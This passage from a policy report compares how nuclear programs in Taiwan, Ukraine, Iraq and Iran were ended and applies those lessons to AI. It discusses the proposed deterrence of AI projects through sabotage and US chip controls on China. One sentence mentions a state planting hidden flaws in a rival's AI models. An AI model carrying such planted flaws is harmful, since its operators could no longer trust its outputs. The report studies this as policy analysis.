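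In January 1988 the CIA moved Chang and his family to the United States. Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the program. The administration had feared that General Hau would seize power after Chiang's death and order the bomb built. American specialists oversaw the removal of the heavy water and the spent fuel. Fifty trucks poured concrete into the unfinished plutonium plant, using most of the island's daily concrete production.

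How close Taiwan came to a weapon is unclear. Cheung reports that proliferation experts think the program was near completion, but Burr notes that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Its scientists may have been close to a working design, but without plutonium they were still some way from a weapon. By this report's definition, the 1977 agreement only delayed the program, because Taiwan kept the reactor, the engineers and the goal. The program counts as abandoned from 1988, when Taiwan lost the reactor and the plant, and it has not restarted since.

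### Defence and reactor fuel

The United States could hurt Taiwan by withholding military support or nuclear fuel. It sold Taiwan arms and, until 1979, had a treaty obligation to help defend it. It also supplied enriched uranium for Taiwan's nuclear power stations, which by the mid-1980s had six reactors with a total capacity of 4,900 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A 1978 American law allowed the government to suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its safeguards or its agreement with the United States.

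The Institute for Science and International Security describes Taiwan's choice as one between relying on the United States and going it alone in both security and nuclear supply. Having to replace both mattered because a country can sometimes replace one. When South Africa lost its American fuel, it enriched its own. Taiwan might have tried the same, but the 1977 terms prohibited enrichment and American inspectors kept looking for it. The ban closed one route to a bomb and also kept Taiwan dependent on fuel that the United States could withhold.

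Taiwan did have another fuel supplier. In 1982 the French company Cogema signed a contract that lasted until 2013, its negotiator told the Taipei Times (2021). But he also said he had followed the advice of the second-ranking official at the American Institute in Taiwan, which served as an embassy after 1979, so Cogema probably would not have helped Taiwan much in a dispute with the United States over the bomb.

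The American promise of defence weakened just as Washington was asking Taiwan to rely on it. In January 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing, and the defence treaty with Taiwan lapsed a year later. American law still provided for arms sales but did not require the United States to fight. Around that time a senior Taiwanese official argued at a defence symposium for developing nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". The inequality predicts that a program becomes more attractive when the substitute loses value, and the plutonium work did resume in the 1980s. But the loss of the treaty can't fully explain this, because the Americans had also found secret work before 1979.

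Taiwan still gave up the program in 1988, for much less than a security guarantee. The institute concludes that Taiwan did so without settling its conflict with China and without fully trusting the United States to ensure its survival. Weak protection can be enough if losing it would be much worse, and without American support Taiwan would have faced China alone, with an unfinished bomb that gave China a reason to attack.

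Taiwan is usually, and rightly, counted as a success for American pressure. But it took fifteen years, repeated inspections and a spy near the top of the nuclear program, even though the government could hardly refuse. Burr concludes that even friendly client states are very hard to hold to nonproliferation rules.

### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

Ukraine never ran its own nuclear weapons program. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic warheads, the kind meant for long-range missiles and bombers, and 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukraine. Only Russia and the United States had more. Ukraine also had thousands of shorter-range weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992.

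People still disagree about whether these weapons were really Ukraine's, and this affects the argument about giving them up. Ukrainian officers guarded them, and the government claimed a right to veto their use. But Moscow kept the launch codes and the system for authorising a launch, so Ukraine's president could not have fired a missile. Ukraine had designed and built some of the Soviet Union's best missiles, so its engineers might have been able to bypass the locks or rebuild the warheads, but this would have taken at least a year, and probably longer. Ukraine had no plants to enrich uranium, reprocess plutonium or service ageing warheads, and the missiles were designed to reach North America, so they were poorly suited to use against a neighbour.

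In 1991, V was low but could have risen if Ukraine had invested. The cost of that investment, C, was very high for a new state with a collapsing economy that needed Western recognition and aid. Ukraine had the missiles, the bomb material, the expertise and a great deal of bargaining power, so it did give something up, though not the working deterrent that people often describe.

Ukraine used that bargaining power. In May 1992 it promised to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, but in November 1993 its parliament attached conditions to the transfer of the weapons. The parliament claimed that the arms reduction treaty it was considering covered only 36% of the launchers and 42% of the warheads. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed in Moscow that Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would first supply fuel containing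 100 tons of low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States would advance Russia $60 million towards the cost. Ukraine also got relief on its energy debts, and an American program paid for dismantling the missiles and their silos. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

Ukraine received written promises in the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, Britain and the United States on 5 December 1994. The other three states promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion against it, and not to use nuclear weapons against it. They also agreed to seek UN Security Council action if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

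### A guarantee and an assurance

The best-known security guarantee is Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Even Article 5 lets each member decide what action it thinks necessary, so an ally's confidence also rests on troops stationed on its soil, joint war plans and the damage to the protector's reputation if it did not help.

Ukraine received only assurances in the Budapest Memorandum. Russia promised not to attack it, but nobody promised to fight Russia if it attacked. American negotiators deliberately chose "assurances" for the English text, but the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that also means "guarantees", and many Ukrainians understood the promise that way. The memorandum set no penalty for a breach, and Russia could veto any appeal to the Security Council.

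In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine called for consultations under the memorandum, and Russia's foreign minister declined to take part. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and limited aid. Russia invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. Western governments then supplied very large amounts of weapons and money, but they sent no troops to fight.

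Russia broke its promise. The United States and Britain kept theirs, but that was little comfort to Ukraine. Strictly speaking, the invasions discredit assurances, especially from the state most likely to attack. They are weak evidence about guarantees, since Russia has not invaded a NATO member. A government deciding whether to give up a weapon may not make that distinction, though. Some Taiwanese who think Chang betrayed his country point to Ukraine, and officials and analysts in Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw have again begun to discuss whether American allies should have their own nuclear weapons. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* predicts that even treaty allies will look more closely at what they have been promised.

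An example with invented numbers shows the effect on future bargains. Suppose a state would value protection at 60 if the protector kept its word, and a nuclear program at a net 40. If it sees a 90% chance that the protector will keep its word, it should value the offer at 54. If the news from Ukraine lowers its estimate to 50%, the offer is worth 30, and the program becomes the better choice even though the offer hasn't changed.

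Nobody can know whether a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have escaped invasion. The weapons might have deterred Russia, or trying to take control of the warheads might have caused a crisis with both Moscow and Washington in the 1990s. Given what Ukraine could do with the weapons in 1994, the fuel, aid and recognition it got in return made the deal reasonable. The weakness was that Ukraine handed over all the warheads within about two years, while the promise it received had to hold indefinitely.

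### What the comparative studies found

Two cases can't show whether protection usually works. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical comparison of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. South Korea fits this pattern both in starting its program after the United States withdrew some 20,000 troops in 1971 and in cancelling the purchase of a French reprocessing plant under American pressure in 1976.

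Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American protection alone did not end West Germany's nuclear ambitions. In his account, West Germany gave them up because Washington threatened to end that protection if it did not. He thinks such coercion succeeds when the ally depends heavily on its protector and believes both that it will lose protection if it builds the bomb and that it will keep protection if it doesn't. Taiwan fits this account better than it fits the idea that a guarantee works by reassuring an ally so well that it no longer wants a bomb.

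Sanctions look much weaker at first. In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that once a nuclear weapons program had started, American sanctions ended it in only 3 of 22 cases. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Several scholars review the book in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this count misses most of the effect. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and new data on American sanctions. He finds that after Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible, states that depended on the United States for trade or security were less likely to start a program. The states that started one anyway were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions had little effect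 on them. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares judging sanctions by these states to judging speed limits by the drivers who get tickets and ignoring everyone who slowed down.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 30 states would like the bomb, and 20 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions keeps 18 of these from starting a weapons program. The other two misjudge the threat, start programs, and give them up when sanctions arrive. The ten independent states start programs and continue them. Among the 12 programs that began, sanctions succeed in 2 cases, or 17%. Among all 30 states, sanctions or the threat of them succeed in 20 cases, or 67%.

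According to Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), sanctions can stop a nuclear program that is already running only if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. Taiwan meets both conditions, because it depended on the United States and started its program in the 1960s, before the American sanctions laws existed.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points out that the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their own restrictions in the mid-1970s, which makes the effect of American sanctions hard to separate from the effect of those restrictions. Fuhrmann accepts that Miller took NPT membership into account, but suspects that the treaty may still explain some of the change after 1976.

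The same kind of selection complicates the evidence on guarantees. The United States often protected rich, threatened states that were especially able and likely to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan. If those states would have been more likely than others to go nuclear without protection, a simple comparison makes guarantees look less effective than they are. But protected states were also more likely to host American troops, trade with the United States and have governments that already trusted it. They might have stayed non-nuclear without a formal guarantee, in which case the comparison overstates its effect. Statistical controls for wealth, threats and trade help, but they can't capture how much a cabinet trusted Washington. The documents from Taiwan, which record threats and the responses to them, are therefore in some ways better evidence than the statistics.

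### Rewards and threats together

Scholars disagree about how well rewards work. In his book, Miller argues that they are less effective than sanctions. Andrew Coe, also in the roundtable, doubts this, because a reward for stopping and a punishment for continuing both make stopping more attractive relative to continuing. He thinks rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped. In *Delaying Doomsday*, Mehta (2020) studied why some states that had begun nuclear weapons work reversed course. She argues that rewards work best when backed by the threat of military force.

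These findings can be reconciled, because S includes only what an actor gains by stopping, and a reward it would get anyway adds nothing. For example, a bomb might be worth 50 after costs to a hypothetical state with no ally, but only 20 to the same state with an ally, because the ally already protects it from most of the danger. The alliance itself is worth 60.

| | Builds the bomb | Stops | Better choice |
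|---|---|---|---|
| Protection comes regardless | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 | Build |
| Protection ends if it builds | 50 | 60 | Stop |

The alliance is equally valuable in both rows. Unconditional protection lowers the value of building the bomb from 50 to 20, which still leaves a reason to build it. Protection that depends on stopping the weapons program removes that reason, and the ally makes it conditional by threatening to withdraw it. The same would hold for an offer of access to foreign AI models in place of a national program.

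### When protection replaced a program

The United States was Taiwan's only possible protector. Japan and Israel had been no help in the 1960s, and no other power would defend the island against China. Coe attributes part of the general American success in keeping allies from getting the bomb to the Soviet Union. He thinks the superpowers cooperated in denying it to both sides' allies because each expected the other to arm its friends in reply. An ally with a second possible protector could have played the two off against each other. Three states backed Ukraine's memorandum, but none had accepted responsibility for defending Ukraine, and one of them, Russia, was the likely attacker.

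A state also has to depend on its protector so much that losing the protector would be worse than going without the bomb. Taiwan relied on the United States for both arms and fuel, while North Korea was prepared to lose whatever it needed from Washington.

The protector must also be able to make a credible threat to leave, which is hard when it has its own reasons to stay. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, so it set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, and Pakistan went on to build a bomb. The threat to leave Taiwan was credible because the United States was already moving its diplomatic recognition to Beijing, but that move also made American protection less reliable. A protector has to convince its client that it will leave if the client cheats and stay if it doesn't, and Washington did the first better than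 the second with Taiwan.

Finally, the protector has to be able to detect cheating. Taiwan's promises of 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978 did not end the program, and each time inspectors, diplomats or intelligence showed the Americans that something was still going on. They had physical things to look for, such as a fuel pond with an extra exit or a plant that needed heavy shielding. Even so, they needed Chang for evidence that Taiwan could not deny.

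## Stopping a program by force: bombed reactors and the proposal to sabotage AI projects

Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons program because it risked losing the protection of the United States. Governments usually have no such leverage over a rival, so they may decide to destroy its program instead. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that the threat of similar attacks could restrain AI developers.

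### Osirak and the program that followed it

Iraq bought Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor, from France in 1976. According to *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, written for the Arms Control Association by former State Department official Bennett Ramberg, Iraq had wanted a heavy-water plant, which would have made more plutonium, but France insisted on a different design. French staff would manage the reactor until 1989, the IAEA would inspect it, and France could withhold fuel if Iraq misused it. Saddam Hussein was nevertheless telling his aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel.

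To stop Iraq's reactor project, Israel tried diplomacy with France and then leaked alarming stories to the press. In April 1979 saboteurs set off explosions in the French warehouse that held the reactor core. Assassins also killed three scientists who worked on the project, but the work went on. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it began operating. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), CIA analysts listed the containment vessel and the control room among the losses. They called the raid a significant setback that probably had not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

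Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's nuclear program had drifted before the raid, without steady political direction or large facilities beyond the inspectors' reach. Iraq wanted Osirak mainly for experience it could use if it later acquired a better, uninspected reactor. In her account, the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, though it had to take a slower and harder technical route.

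With the French gone, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, using centrifuges and electromagnets. According to figures from the political scientist Dan Reiter, cited in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller figure, a tenfold increase in scientists and money that Saddam promised for one research site. Neither figure is a careful count, but both sources describe a program that expanded after the bombing.

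Saddam might have started a secret program even without the raid, since he already wanted the bomb and was at war with Iran. But the State Department's intelligence branch predicted much of what happened. In a classified assessment described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), it judged that the raid might have done more harm than good and that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors. Israel probably destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to produce a bomb, and drove out the foreigners best placed to notice an attempt to build one.

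The *Foreign Affairs* critique credits Israeli air strikes with ending the Iraqi and Syrian programs. This is misleading for Iraq, which was within a few years of a weapon by 1991 and lost its program because it invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. American and allied bombers in that war missed much of the secret enrichment work because their planners did not know about it. International inspectors, who had the authority to dismantle what they found, eliminated the rest of the program.

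Syria is the better example of force working, since it has not rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed at al-Kibar in 2007. North Korea had engineered the reactor, and Ramberg thinks an attack can end a program when the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer similarly suggests that a state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that can already make its own fissile material may hurry to finish. Iraq does not fit this pattern well, because it had mastered little of the technology by 1981 but still redoubled its efforts. Money and determination probably matter as much as the technical stage.

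### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025, when Israel began a twelve-day war that the United States joined, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program.

IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes. Since then, Iran has admitted them to almost nothing except the Bushehr power station. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports on a confidential IAEA document of 13 November 2026, in which the agency said it could not verify the state or location of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Both figures are for Iran's stock before the war. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that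 the agency's inability to check is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything to weapons.

Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the fighting eased in April without a settlement. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that autumn that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). This is the best evidence that the strikes set Iran back, although it is weak evidence about places the agency has never seen. Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Washington meets Iran's conditions. Some Iranians want their country to leave the NPT, which Grossi told reporters would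 be unwise (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

The strikes have very probably delayed Iran's enrichment, though nobody outside the country can measure by how much. They have not led Iran to abandon its nuclear program. As far as anyone knows, Iran still has the uranium, and it never conceded that it had a weapons program to give up.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) is by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each side held back from a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate in kind. They say they are describing a standoff that may soon arise, not calling for attacks.

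The standoff would begin when one country neared superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Suppose an American developer hands its AI research over entirely to AI systems, a step the paper calls an intelligence recursion. Each generation of models would design the next, and a lead of a few months might become impossible to close. Chinese spies notice, and China's leaders fear that the United States will invent weapons that make their nuclear forces useless, or that the Americans will lose control of the AI. China threatens to sabotage the project. If the work continues, China starts with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and keeps missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. American leaders expect to lose the project or end up in a war over it, so they hold back. They can threaten Chinese projects in the same way, so China holds back too.

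The political scientist James Fearon thinks the fear behind this scenario is exaggerated. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival. He reasons that the attacker could not test its plan in advance, and the defender could use decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, notes that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could be enough to start an attack.

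In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that MAIM resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear work more than it resembles mutual assured destruction, because a state would act before its rival had the weapon. They hope to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify. Even if MAIM succeeded, then, it would produce a long pause rather than abandonment.

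For this to work, each side has to see what the other is building, and both have to understand which step would provoke an attack. The attacker must also be able to do lasting damage without the conflict escalating out of control.

### Seeing the project and agreeing on a line

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for well-resourced states to get in. But a state can see a project and still misjudge it, as Israel did when it mistook the drifting program at Osirak for an imminent threat. A data centre is harder to interpret than a reactor, since the same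 chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions.

Drawing the line may be even harder. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction has an unmistakable trigger, a nuclear attack. In a later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes how a country could gradually add computing power and enlarge its training runs, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

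Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous AI research is a clear enough line. Another critic, David Abecassis, worries that such research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. This argument is reasonable for sudden attacks, such as blacking out a power grid, but less convincing for AI research, which companies are likely to hand over to machines one task at a time.

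### Chips, algorithms and dispersed computing

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about hardware is stronger. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that a developer cannot easily put them underground. They think powerful states could also block the supply of new chips for months or years.

But no attack can destroy an algorithm that researchers already know. Iraq's scientists took what they had learned into the secret program. If better methods each year halve the computing power needed for a given result, destroying three-quarters of a developer's chips would set it back about two years, even without replacements. Replacements would shorten the delay, though a shortage of machines for experiments would lengthen it.

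A developer could also spread its training across many sites or pay for protected ones. Delaney thinks this would take so much time and money that a rival might catch up. He also describes a subtler kind of sabotage, in which China plants hidden flaws in American models, or merely claims to have, and the Americans no longer trust them with military work. That might do more lasting harm than a break-in that stops the machines. According to Ramberg, cyberattacks on the computers that ran Iran's centrifuges seem to have delayed its nuclear program by only months.

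Protecting data centres can make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, creating a "dangerously unstable situation". MAIM's supporters therefore want countries to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like escalation. Delaney lists policies that would suit someone who favours MAIM, including stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity and building data centres far from other important sites. Limiting cybersecurity has a serious drawback, because a project that a rival government can sabotage is also easier to steal from.

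### The risk of war

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states at all. A state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. In an invented example, winning the race is worth 100, losing the program leaves a state with zero, and sabotage succeeds nine times in ten. Racing is then worth 10 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the state races. The threat works only if successful sabotage brings further harm of more than about 11, or if stopping brings a reward of more than 10.

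Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project even if nobody attacked. In the example, that expense would be enough to deter racing if protection cost more than 10. They also think small early attacks would let both sides learn how serious the other was before anyone used missiles. If the expense were not enough, the remaining deterrent would be the danger of a wider war, which critics of MAIM fear most. The alternative is to reward a state for not racing, most obviously with restraint by its rival. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also be willing to limit its own AI work in exchange.

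Two proposals aim instead to make attacks less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both approaches give up the vulnerability that MAIM depends on, and neither would by itself make anyone stop developing frontier AI.

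Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to strip it of power, a 60% chance that China would then attack in ways that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The chance of the first two is 42%, so by his estimates a serious delay is considerably more likely than the United States backing down. These are one analyst's guesses, but that ordering is plausible.

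Delay could matter more in AI than it did in Iraq, where a bomb finished ten years late would still have given the country a nuclear weapon. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart, so a six-month setback could cancel a leader's advantage. Sabotage might therefore keep one country from becoming dominant without stopping either from training frontier models, and the attacker would have to be ready to do it again. Both countries have the money and skill to rebuild, which Syria lacked. A country that relied on imported chips and foreign engineers would be easier to stop by force, but such a country is unlikely to be leading the race.

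Force helped end Iraq's nuclear program once inspectors could follow it up. At least one draft AI treaty includes enforcement clauses. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual threats will push governments to inspect each other's data centres and verify where chips are. In Iran, inspectors were already present nearly every day before the attacks, and they lost access because of the attacks.

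## China under American chip controls, 2022 to 2026: delay or abandonment?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI industry by denying it advanced chips. The policy is closer to the fuel cut-offs that led South Africa to enrich its own uranium than to the air strikes on Iraq and Syria. It raises two terms in the inequality, the lag (L) and the cost of continuing (C). Even so, Chinese developers stayed roughly half a year behind the best American models, partly by renting or smuggling the chips they could not buy. In November 2026 Washington acted against chip rentals, and within weeks several Chinese developers reported delays.

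### Four years of rules

The first Trump administration restricted individual companies, most importantly Huawei, the telecoms group that now makes China's leading AI chips. The rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips in general, along with equipment for making them. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026), by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, explains that Washington's focus had shifted from who might obtain a technology to what limited how far China's AI could advance. In 2023 the United States barred Chinese companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates. In 2024 it also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

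None of these rules clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting time on chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China.

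In January 2026 the second Trump administration loosened the controls by creating a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could already sell to China in limited numbers. The H200 also outperformed anything Chinese companies could make. Congress was discussing limits on renting chips that same month, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the combination as mixed signals.

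Beijing then kept most of the H200s out. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Chinese government withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong, while urging companies to use Chinese chips. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China even though it held some export licences. The chips would have helped China reach the frontier sooner, but Beijing accepted a longer lag so that its own chipmakers would have customers.

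The November 2026 rule followed a scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. BIS (2026) said the rule would keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, the 2022 chip that analysts usually use as a unit of computing power.

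The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres if their owners start renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule makes it harder for chip factories to take orders from designers that BIS has not approved. The rule took effect on 19 November. Some operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will consider each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

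### Why chip controls can bite

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, lists goods that can serve both civilian and weapons programs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) counted between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item on the list, but only one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain.

A buyer needs only one willing seller. Taiwan looked for reprocessing technology in France, Belgium and then the Netherlands, but a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines has no second supplier to approach. A few governments can therefore block those sales if they agree.

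The effects are clearest in Chinese chip factories. SMIC, the state-backed company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot advance beyond 7-nanometre manufacturing because of the limits on equipment, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CFR assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it considered very generous. Even so, Huawei's output of computing power as a share of Nvidia's would fall from about 5% to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia is making better chips and more of them.

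Memory is also scarce. CXMT, China's main hope for high-bandwidth memory, has begun making the generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to an analysis in Hindustan Times. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that chips and memory are the constraint that matters. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that can't make up for a shortage of chips.

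Other estimates also show a large gap in China's production, though some come from advocates of tighter controls. In a June 2026 paper for the Hudson Institute, one such advocate, David Feith, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He also reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips is under 4% of what Nvidia shipped worldwide, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. The exact share depends on what each analyst counts, but both estimates are under 4%.

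Chinese developers have therefore relied on foreign hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western chips. The first model that reportedly used only Chinese hardware came out in January 2024.

### How the chips got through

Belfield's comparison covers how many companies make a product but not how many buy it. Enriched uranium moves in small, supervised quantities between a few customers, whereas Nvidia sells millions of chips to businesses worldwide. Nvidia knows who first buys its chips but may not know where they go next or who is using them.

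Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the computing power China had. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so most of the median is inferred.

Trade records support part of that inference. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, points to this gap as possible evidence of smuggling, although customs records also disagree for innocent reasons. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and company data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and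 reshipment through South-east Asia.

By the autumn of 2026, China was getting more computing power by renting chips overseas than by smuggling them. The Institute for Progress estimated that China had access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about one million of them in overseas data centres. Hindustan Times reports that remote access accounted for nearly a quarter of the total and smuggling for another fifth. Together, the two routes supplied about 45% of China's computing power, and Washington is now trying to close both.

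The 45% figure is only approximate, and other analysts get somewhat different shares. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of all China's compute, but a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, since rented chips sit in larger clusters than most Chinese ones. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third of the total. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, says roughly 30%. The total is uncertain too, because an H100-equivalent counts only a chip's operations per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that memory and software also affect how useful a chip is.

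Chinese developers have also borrowed from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that looked like distillation, and attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation and credits changes in the model's design. Chip controls don't directly restrict distillation, although a distilled model still takes chips to train and run.

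The new rule leaves several openings. Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States, at least until BIS clarifies the text. The rule requires no licence for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. The largest data centre operator in the Malaysian state of Johor earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe. A consultant quoted in Hindustan Times thinks middlemen may offer chips in Japan or Kazakhstan.

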